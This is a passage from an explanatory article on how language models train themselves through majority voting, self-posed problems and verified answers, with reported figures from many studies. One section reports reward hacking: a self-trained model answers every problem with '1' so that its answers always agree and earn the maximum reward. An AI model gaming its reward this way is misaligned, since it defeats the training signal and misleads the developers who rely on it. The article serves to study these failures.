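For p = 60% this is 68%, but for p = 40% it is 32%, so voting lowers the chance of a correct answer when p is below 50%. More votes strengthen both effects, giving about 98% and 2% with 101 attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the majority's chance of being correct approaches 100% as the number of votes grows, provided that p is above 50%.

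A good average does not guarantee that this condition holds for each question. If p is 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, the average is 60%, and taking the majority of five votes lowers it to 58%. The right answer can win with a smaller share when there are many possible wrong answers. If it has a share of 30% and no wrong answer has more than 10%, it almost always wins when many votes are taken.

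Training a model on its own majority answers turns a slight preference into near certainty. Suppose that in each round the model learns to give each answer as often as a majority vote of five samples would choose it. On a question that starts at 60% accuracy, accuracy rises to 68%, 81%, 95% and 99.9% over four rounds. On one that starts at 40%, it falls to 32%, 19%, 5% and 0.1%. If half the questions are of each kind, overall accuracy stays at 50% while the model becomes almost perfectly consistent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which the probability of the model's most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

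As with a judge model's labels, more votes average out noise but not bias, which here means a wrong answer that the model favours. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that such an answer is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

### Reinforcement learning on the vote

In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model for one round on its own solutions that agreed with the majority answer, and its reasoning improved. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested whether majority voting could guide a long run of reinforcement learning. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics.

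1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. A program finds the most common final answer to each problem.
3. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. An update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

If 60% of the solutions agree, each of those solutions gets a reward about 0.4 above the average, and each of the others gets one 0.6 below it. Once all the solutions agree, every reward equals the average, and the model can learn nothing more from that problem.

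At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on. When the training problems came from the MATH collection or from past AIME competitions, the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers. When it was trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly harder problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy that true answers produced. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

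### How models game the agreement reward

After 1,200 steps, the self-trained model answered every problem with 1 and a few meaningless words. Identical answers always agree, so it earned the maximum reward. The reward had jumped just as test accuracy fell.

The model can gain more reward from this shortcut on hard problems. If 30% of its answers to a problem match the most common one, it earns an average reward of 0.3 and can gain another 0.7 by always answering "1". With 95% agreement, it can gain only 0.05. This fits what Shafayat and colleagues saw. On the easier MATH problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data. Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented it for three full passes, even when the researchers selected those problems by how often the model's answers agreed, without using the true answers. They warn that longer training could still cause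 a collapse.

Another remedy is to have the starting model vote once and keep those labels throughout training. A model that always answers 1 then earns very little reward, because its answers no longer determine the labels. Training became stable, and the model was about as accurate as with constantly updated votes. So updating the votes apparently added little, and most of the gain was the sharpening described in the previous section. True answers for 1% of the problems were also enough to stop training near the peak.

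Other Qwen models learned similar shortcuts. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B learned to give 0 as its final answer to science questions. In one case it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained by majority vote on MATH. Adding rephrased questions to the training kept the accuracy of the votes stable.

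All these experiments used Qwen models, so the size of the early gains may not carry over to other model families. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that gains in this kind of training can also come from rewards unrelated to correctness, or from test questions that were already in the pretraining data. Doubled accuracy in one model family is therefore weak evidence of what the models learned from the votes. A control run with random rewards would help to separate the effect of the votes from these other effects.

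### Training on the test questions

Since voting needs no answer key, developers can also use it to train a model on the questions they want answered. *TTRL* (2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning and reports that the trained model can do better than a majority vote by the starting model, and nearly as well as a model trained on the same questions with their true answers. It can beat the original vote because training on one question can improve the answers to another, and later votes come from the improved model.

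Shafayat and colleagues tried the same thing and found only limited gains over the starting model's vote. The model did not collapse when trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It soon gave the same answer each time it tried a particular problem, in almost every case, which left nothing more to learn, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that a steady supply of new problems pushes a model towards giving one answer to all of them, while a small fixed set lets it settle on a separate answer for each. However, better scores on the training questions are weak evidence of improvement on new ones, even when the training did not use the correct answers.

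If a model starts out favouring a wrong answer, test-time training reinforces it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round, and uses tools to check answers before rewarding them. Wang and colleagues instead make smaller updates when the vote is so close that a different sample could change the result. Their method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it does not address wrong answers that win clearly.

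### A model that also writes the problems

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model and no training problems. One copy, the Challenger, learns to write mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, learns to answer them. Each round trains the Challenger and then the Solver.

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch.
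2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the Solver again answers each one ten times.
3. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the most common one, and that answer becomes the label.
4. The Solver trains on these questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label.

A question that splits the answers evenly earns the Challenger the full reward of 1. One with nine matching answers out of ten earns 0.2, and one with ten earns nothing. This is meant to produce problems of middling difficulty, from which the Solver can learn the most. But s measures agreement, not accuracy, and the labels are least reliable when the answers are divided, so the most useful questions are also the most likely to have wrong labels.

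Over three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1%, with 5.5 points of the gain coming in the first round. A fourth round lowered the score to 46.5%. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters also levelled off or declined after early gains. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen gained about 5 points, and two OctoThinker models, which are Llama models with extra training, gained 2 to 3 points.

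The labels became less accurate over successive rounds. Huang and colleagues checked the labels for 200 questions per round against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79% were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. GPT-4o can also make mistakes on hard questions, but *Learning What to Practice* (2026) found a similar decline using human-verified answers. In the simplest version of its loop, label accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. Keeping a memory of the Solver's past errors raised the final figure to 72%, and a stricter confidence filter added another 3 points. Even with both, the model's average score peaked in the fifth round.

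*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) applies self-play to open-ended requests. These have no short answers to count, so the model scores itself. The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on existing data, then continued with self-play. With GPT-4o as judge, its win rate against the original model rose from 40.9% to 43.1%. Both figures are below 50%, so unless there were many ties, the original model was still better.

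### Why the questions get worse

Huang and colleagues tested one fixed Solver on questions from different rounds. It scored 59% on first-round questions and 47% on third-round questions, which they took as a sign that the questions were becoming harder. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that a growing share were also defective. It used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, to check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had contradictory assumptions, missing conditions or similar faults.

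The filter made this worse, and only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions it kept were valid. If a question asks for a triangle's area but gives only two sides, the Solver may use a different angle each time. The answers then disagree as they would on a hard but valid problem, so the Challenger receives a high reward and the filter is likely to keep the question.

To test the effect of invalid questions, Li and colleagues trained a Solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of which were invalid. It averaged 46.5%, almost the same as the base model's 46.2%. When GPT-5.6-Sol repaired the invalid questions before training, the score was 49.9%. The stronger model may have improved those questions in other ways too, though the repairs were meant to preserve their subject and difficulty.

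The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the questions in the first round and 69% by the fifth. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so it misses a problem repeated with new names or numbers. In one sample, it put problems of a single type into 22 different groups.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, makes two changes. Before the first round, the Solver learns to answer "INVALID" when a question is faulty, and its verdicts then guide the Challenger and filter the training questions. An unchanged copy of the base model also compares each new question with eight others from the batch. If it finds one of the same type, the Challenger gets no reward. When a tenth of the batch is the same type as a new question, that question has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing. When three tenths are, the chance falls to about 6%.

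Over ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's score peaked at 49.1% in the third round and then fell to 34.6%, well below the starting score. R-Quest kept improving and reached its best score, 51.9%, in the tenth round, even though its majority answer to a valid question was right only 55% of the time by then. R-Zero's majority answer was right 2% of the time.

This is the longest steady run among the self-posing loops described here, but R-Quest had outside help. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the examples that taught the Solver to spot faulty questions, and the Solver kept practising on some of them in every round. Without the feedback on validity, performance again collapsed in the later rounds.

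The comparison also reduces R-Zero's original gain. Both papers give it a best score of 49.1%, but Li and colleagues measured the untrained model at 46.2% instead of 42.6%, which makes the gain 2.9 points rather than the 6.5 that Huang and colleagues reported. More than half of the difference between the two starting scores comes from one test, Minerva, on which the untrained model scored 38.2% in one paper and 51.8% in the other, so some of the reported gain may again have come from format. With OctoThinker-3B, R-Zero's gain was 3.4 points, closer to the originally reported figure.

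### Problems checked by running code

*Absolute Zero* (2025) also has a model write and solve its own problems, but checks the answers by running code. Each problem is based on a short program, and the model has to predict the program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several example inputs and outputs.

Suppose the model proposes a program that reverses a list and doubles each number, with the input 1, 2, 3. Running it gives the right answer, 6, 4, 2, even if the model would have got it wrong every time. The labels therefore stay correct as the problems become harder, whereas the accuracy of R-Zero's votes fell. Programs that crash do not enter the training data, but running the code does not show whether a problem is worth solving.

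Published comparisons don't clearly show how much the better labels help. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, Absolute Zero scored 46.4% in mathematics, less than R-Zero, but it was trained on programming problems while R-Zero was trained on mathematics questions. On general reasoning tests with OctoThinker-3B, Absolute Zero scored 16.0% and R-Zero 11.1%.

### How close can a model come to training on true answers?

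*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a model's own verdicts with training on true answers to the same problems. It uses logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Bob can't be telling the truth, because Ann would then be a knight who had made a false statement. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who said so, is a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

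The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight. Humans supplied the puzzles but not the solutions. In the basic method, a model writes several solutions and judges each one repeatedly as correct or incorrect. The vote is over these verdicts, not the answers. A solution counts as right if the share of "correct" verdicts reaches a threshold, such as 60%, and as wrong if the share of "incorrect" verdicts does. The program discards the rest and trains the model on pairs of right and wrong solutions by direct preference optimisation.

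In a version that uses more compute, the model revises a solution after judging it incorrect. If it then judges the revision correct, the original and the revision become a training pair. The table gives average accuracy across all puzzle sizes for three Gemma 3 models, with the best threshold for each.

| Model | Start | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
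| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model barely improved at one of four thresholds and ended below its starting accuracy at the other three. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31.2% in relative terms, about three fifths of what it gained from true answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that self-training needs a starting accuracy of around 30%, because a weaker model's verdicts contain too many errors. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models in one family, none with a starting accuracy between 8% and 31%.

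When the largest model revised its solutions, it scored within a point of the result from training on true answers. However, that result comes from the basic method, so combining true answers with revisions might have scored higher. The choice of threshold also makes the self-trained models look better. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the basic method's results ranged from 47.5%, which was no gain, to 51.1%, depending on the threshold. A developer without true answers would have no sure way to pick the best one.

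The gains did carry over to harder puzzles. With the basic method, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to 17.5%, compared with 21.4% with true answers. Further rounds of self-training helped less each time. Average accuracy across all puzzle sizes rose from 40.7% after one round to 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three, still below one round with true answers. Moving from small puzzles to ones with four or five people worked slightly better, at 44.8%.

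True answers were most useful in the second stage of training. A model trained on its own verdicts for the small puzzles and then on true answers for the larger ones reached 53.3%, the same as with true answers in both stages. Training on true answers first and the model's own verdicts second gave at most 48.0%, and two of the four thresholds lowered the score. In this experiment, self-training could replace the labels for the easy problems but not for the harder ones.

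Outside these puzzles the gains were smaller. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma on its own verdicts about a broad set of reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on 500 MATH problems and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 73.5% to 76.0% on the MATH problems and fell from 18.1% to 17.6% on the knights and knaves puzzles. The trained Qwen2.5 did better than models trained with Absolute Zero on all five tests, but this is weak evidence about which method is better, because Qwen2.5 had already been instruction-tuned and the Absolute Zero models had started from base models.

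## What changes when answers are checked from outside?

In the knights and knaves experiments, a model's own verdicts could replace true answers for small puzzles but not for larger ones. An answer key doesn't become less reliable as problems get harder, so a loop that uses one should avoid the errors a model misses when it checks its own answers. The first loops to use answer keys discarded solutions with a wrong final answer and trained on the rest.

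### STaR

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to reason in steps before answering. They had few worked examples of such reasoning but many questions with known answers. They used GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated four steps.

1. The model sees a few worked examples, about ten for most tasks, and then writes its reasoning and an answer for each question.
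2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answer matches the key.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. Successful attempts join the training data without the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on these solutions, and the tuned model starts the next round.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and on GSM8K.

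| Task | Untuned, with worked examples | Tuned to answer at once | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched the 73.0% accuracy of GPT-3, a model 30 times larger that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer directly. In a third task, GPT-J learned to add numbers of up to five digits. Its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round, and its overall accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds.

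Zelikman and colleagues ran each experiment until accuracy levelled off, which on GSM8K took 36 rounds without hints. The model learns nothing from a failed attempt, so progress ends when it stops solving new problems. Hints can extend the process, but in ten more rounds on GSM8K they added only 0.5% of the problems, and the final training set covered only 28.7%. The loop also needs some initial ability, and GPT-2 had too little even for addition.

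### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped the hints and sampled more solutions. In their method, ReST-EM, Google's PaLM 2 models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 programs for each of 2,342 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with tests. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, fine-tuned the original model on them, and started again with the tuned model.

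Training maximises the average of

r(x,y) log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to solution y of problem x, and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wrong solutions therefore drop out of the sum.

Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 and 6.3 points for the largest. Most of the gain came in the first round, and the largest model scored 41.0% after the second and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, almost all the improvement came in the first round, and the second round lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect the models were overfitting to a small set of problems.

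Repeating the process did help on MATH. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3% accuracy, lower than after two or three ordinary rounds. On the same 5,000 or so questions, with one solution each, training on the model's own solutions gave higher accuracy than training on human-written ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

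### How much information enters

Each verdict is either "right" or "wrong", so it carries at most one bit of information. A round of ReST-EM on MATH produces 7,500 × 32 = 240,000 verdicts, or at most 30 kilobytes. The real amount is smaller, because a verdict carries a full bit only when the model has an even chance of being right. At a 90% success rate it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08.

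Checking answers to the same question repeatedly also can't provide more information than the correct answer. The CommonsenseQA training set has 9,741 questions with five options each, so its answer key contains at most 9,741 × log₂ 5 ≈ 22,600 bits, less than 3 kilobytes. When Zelikman and colleagues used this key to tune GPT-J to answer directly, the model reached 60.0%. STaR used the same key to select reasoning that the model had written, and scored 12.5 points higher. This is further evidence that much of the improvement from such loops comes from computation.

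The questions bring in more information than the answers do. People chose problems that were solvable, clearly stated and suitably difficult, whereas by the fifth round most of the questions R-Zero generated for itself were invalid. Singh and colleagues list as their method's main limitations that it needs such a problem set and a way to score answers.

### Why the gains still shrink

With a perfect check, the generation-verification gap is 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Hard problems therefore have the most room for improvement, but they contribute the fewest training examples. Suppose a model attempts two problems eight times each, solving the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. On average, it produces 7.2 correct solutions to the first and 0.8 to the second, so nine tenths of the training examples come from a problem it can already solve. There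 is also a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that it produces no correct solutions to the second.

Taking more samples and limiting the number kept per problem reduces this imbalance. With ReST-EM's settings for MATH, the easy problem contributes ten solutions and the hard one about 3.2, and the hard problem's chance of contributing none falls to 3%. But a problem the model solves 1% of the time still has a 72% chance of contributing none.

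Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, measured the imbalance in models that process both images and text. They ran a loop like ReST-EM for five rounds on 7,980 mathematics problems, mainly with Qwen2-VL-7B. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but in one set of correct solutions, 51.1% were for the easiest level and only 1.5% for the hardest. Problems the model always solved made up a larger share of the data with each round.

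Sampling more solutions per problem did not solve this. After one round, a model trained with 16 attempts per problem was 3.9 points ahead of one trained with four, but after five rounds it was 0.4 points behind. It worked better to repeat the solutions to hard problems until every solved problem appeared equally often. With 16 attempts, this raised final accuracy on similar problems from 43.0% to 47.1%. Restarting attempts at hard problems from intermediate steps of correct solutions gave 47.7%. However, two of the four rebalancing methods lowered the average score of another model, InternVL2.5-4B, at the same number of attempts.

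A text-only study, *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026), found the same imbalance on MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. Its method, HSIR, recovers training examples from failed solutions. When a failed solution mentions the right answer before giving a wrong one, a program cuts off the reasoning at that mention and has the model answer immediately. Of the questions the model got wrong in all ten attempts, nearly 70% had at least one solution that could be cut this way. HSIR also filters out correct solutions with repetitive reasoning.

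The table shows accuracy on MedQA for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in per cent.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.1 | 36.0 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| ReST-EM | 38.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 45.5 |
| HSIR | 38.1 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 46.6 |

When Zhong and colleagues extended the experiment to five rounds, the accuracy of STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell. HSIR kept improving, but by less each round, which they take as a sign of an upper limit. Recovering failed solutions probably accounts for most of HSIR's early advantage, since one round with that change alone gave 44.5%, against 42.7% for the filter alone.

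The loop also depended on a stronger model. Before the first round, Zhong and colleagues tuned each model on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B, one round of ReST-EM then raised accuracy by 6.2 points. When the model wrote these initial traces itself, with three of DeepSeek-R1's as examples, the gain was only 1.1 points, and HSIR's gain fell from 6.7 to 1.5. Every run used the same answer key, so the key helped little without good reasoning to select from.

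In a single round, the answer key added little. When Zhong and colleagues replaced it with the majority answer among the model's attempts, ReST-EM's average gain across three models and two tasks fell only from 4.7 to 3.9 points. This fits the earlier experiments on voting, where true answers helped most in long runs and on hard problems.

### Checked answers in released models

Meta found that outside checks mattered when it trained Llama 3. According to its 2024 report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, programming examples written by the largest, 405-billion-parameter version improved the smaller versions, but training the largest version on its own examples did not help and could make it worse. Meta then added execution feedback, in which the model wrote tests for each of its programs, Meta ran them, and the model revised the programs that failed. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong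 at first but correct after revision.

Meta described this as the remedy but published no scores comparing the two versions of the data, so the size of the effect is unknown. The check was also only partly external, because the programs were run against tests the model had written itself, and it could have misunderstood the problem in the same way when writing both.

DeepSeek relied on checked answers much more heavily. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and a reward for using the required format, which produced the large gain on AIME 2024 described earlier. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it expected the model to exploit their errors over a long training run. But the rewards did not cover readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. To build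 most of the reasoning data it later used for distillation, it sampled solutions from a partly trained model and kept the correct ones, much as ReST-EM does.

Reinforcement learning treats easy and hard problems more evenly than filtering does. The method DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with others at the same problem. If R is an attempt's reward, the weight it gets in the update is

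A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven succeed, each success gets 0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65, so a success counts seven times as much when it is the only one in its group. Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward still provide no training signal, but they are equally common for problems with success rates of 90% and 10%.

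In small experiments, this has not given reinforcement learning a clear advantage. Zhong and colleagues ran GRPO for 300 steps on three Qwen2.5 models, raising the average score on MedQA and GSM8K from 62.5% to 69.2%. Three rounds of ReST-EM reached 69.7%. They stopped GRPO early because of its cost, so the comparison doesn't show what a long run would achieve.

Developers now also generate problems with a check in mind, as NVIDIA does for its Nemotron models.

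### How good must a verifier be?

Not every verifier is as accurate as an answer key. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many mistakes one can make. Suppose a model assigns each example to one of two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the remaining data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or equivalently if

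p < φ / (φ + ψ).

Feng and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp for a linear classifier trained on unlimited data. The new classifier always agrees with the best possible one if the share of wrong labels is below the threshold, and never does if it is above. The threshold is 50% without a verifier. A verifier that keeps 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones raises it to 80%, so the classifier would still match the best possible one if 79% of the labels were wrong before filtering. Keeping 8% of right labels and 2% of wrong ones would work equally well, because only the ratio matters when data are unlimited.

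The result is so sharp because scattered errors cancel out in a large enough dataset. It is less reassuring when a verifier's mistakes are concentrated on one kind of question, as with the judge in the earlier example that preferred the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its answer was within 1% of the true values for 20.2% of matrices. When they generated 50 candidate answers by beam search, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. An outside check helps most in cases like this, where the model could often produce a correct answer but could not identify it.

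A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates the generating model's good outputs from its bad ones, so a more capable verifier isn't always better. When Feng and colleagues trained on news summaries written by Llama 2, selecting the summaries with Llama 3 gave worse results than selecting them with Llama 2.

### Where repeated verification leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when a model trains repeatedly on examples that an imperfect verifier accepts. In their linear regression setting, θ* stands for the true weights and θ_c for what the verifier believes them to be. The verifier accepts an example with inputs x and output y if

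|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where r sets how strict the verifier is and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

In the first round, filtering can reduce the error by removing some of the random variation left by a small original dataset. It can also pull the model towards the verifier's incorrect estimate, θ_c. Over many rounds the second effect dominates, and the model converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the end point.

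The boiled egg is a one-dimensional example. Suppose the correct time is six minutes, but the verifier accepts any time between five and eight, a range centred on six and a half. If a model starts with times scattered around eight minutes, the verifier rejects those above eight, so the model's average falls each round until it settles at six and a half. Its error shrinks from two minutes to half a minute and stays there. A model that starts at five minutes moves up past the correct time and also settles at six and a half, so its error falls to zero and then grows to half a minute. Both patterns match Yi and colleagues' prediction that early gains level off, and may reverse, unless the verifier is unbiased.

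They also trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of training on its own output, filtered by the verifier, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filtering, the digits degraded badly. The verifier must have supplied much of the information that the 500 images lacked.

An exact answer key has no bias, so this theory sets no limit on how far STaR or ReST-EM can go. But it assumes that every direction in the input space keeps the same number of accepted examples. In practice, hard problems contribute few examples or none, so a loop can stall long before the verifier limits it.

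### Right answers for wrong reasons

Checking a final answer doesn't verify the steps that led to it. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right option on a four-option question in 10% of attempts and guesses at random otherwise. It is then right 32.5% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25), and 69% of the solutions that pass are lucky guesses. This share grows as questions get harder, so gathering more "correct" solutions to hard questions can also bring in more bad reasoning.

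When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more solutions at a higher temperature, more of them combined a right answer with wrong reasoning. In the addition task, the written steps became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Singh and colleagues left out STaR's hints because, in early tests, the hints greatly increased the number of such solutions. Selecting by final answer can still improve reasoning to some extent. When crowdworkers compared explanations for questions GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, they were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher.

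HSIR's recovered solutions carry the same risk. In an example from the paper, the model first gives the drug allopurinol as the answer, then writes that if this is not among the options, "perhaps the answer is D". D is correct, so the program keeps the text up to that point for training, although the reasoning is little more than a guess.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the average response to the hardest problems shrank by 56.5% over five rounds, to 136 tokens, and some responses contained no reasoning. When they added a self-correction step and removed answers without reasoning, the average score rose from 42.9% to 44.2%.

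### Flawed checks and unchecked fields

The check can be wrong. One CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, but only the train station is marked correct. A filter based on this answer key throws out sensible reasoning that leads to the airport.

Tests of programs more often err by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. Suppose a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing each of five independent tests. About 3% of wrong programs will then pass all five. If the model solves an easy problem 90% of the time, nearly all the programs that pass are right. If it solves a hard one 1% of the time, about three quarters of the programs that pass are wrong. A test suite that is adequate for easy problems can therefore let mostly wrong programs into the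 training data for hard ones.

When no program can check the answer, a developer can use people or a judge model as the verifier, but in Yi and colleagues' analysis the model then converges to that verifier's beliefs. The alternative is to train on checkable problems and hope the improvement carries over to other fields. Singh and colleagues found no major losses on 23 varied reasoning tasks after ReST-EM, and the model trained on MATH did somewhat better on them when it reasoned in steps.

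Zhong and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they used preference optimisation to train Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of its own right and wrong GSM8K solutions. Over three rounds, its GSM8K score stayed between 91.4% and 92.0%, but its MedQA accuracy fell from 52.6% after the first round to 41.3% after the third. When they used HSIR to select solutions, MedQA accuracy stayed at about 53.5%.
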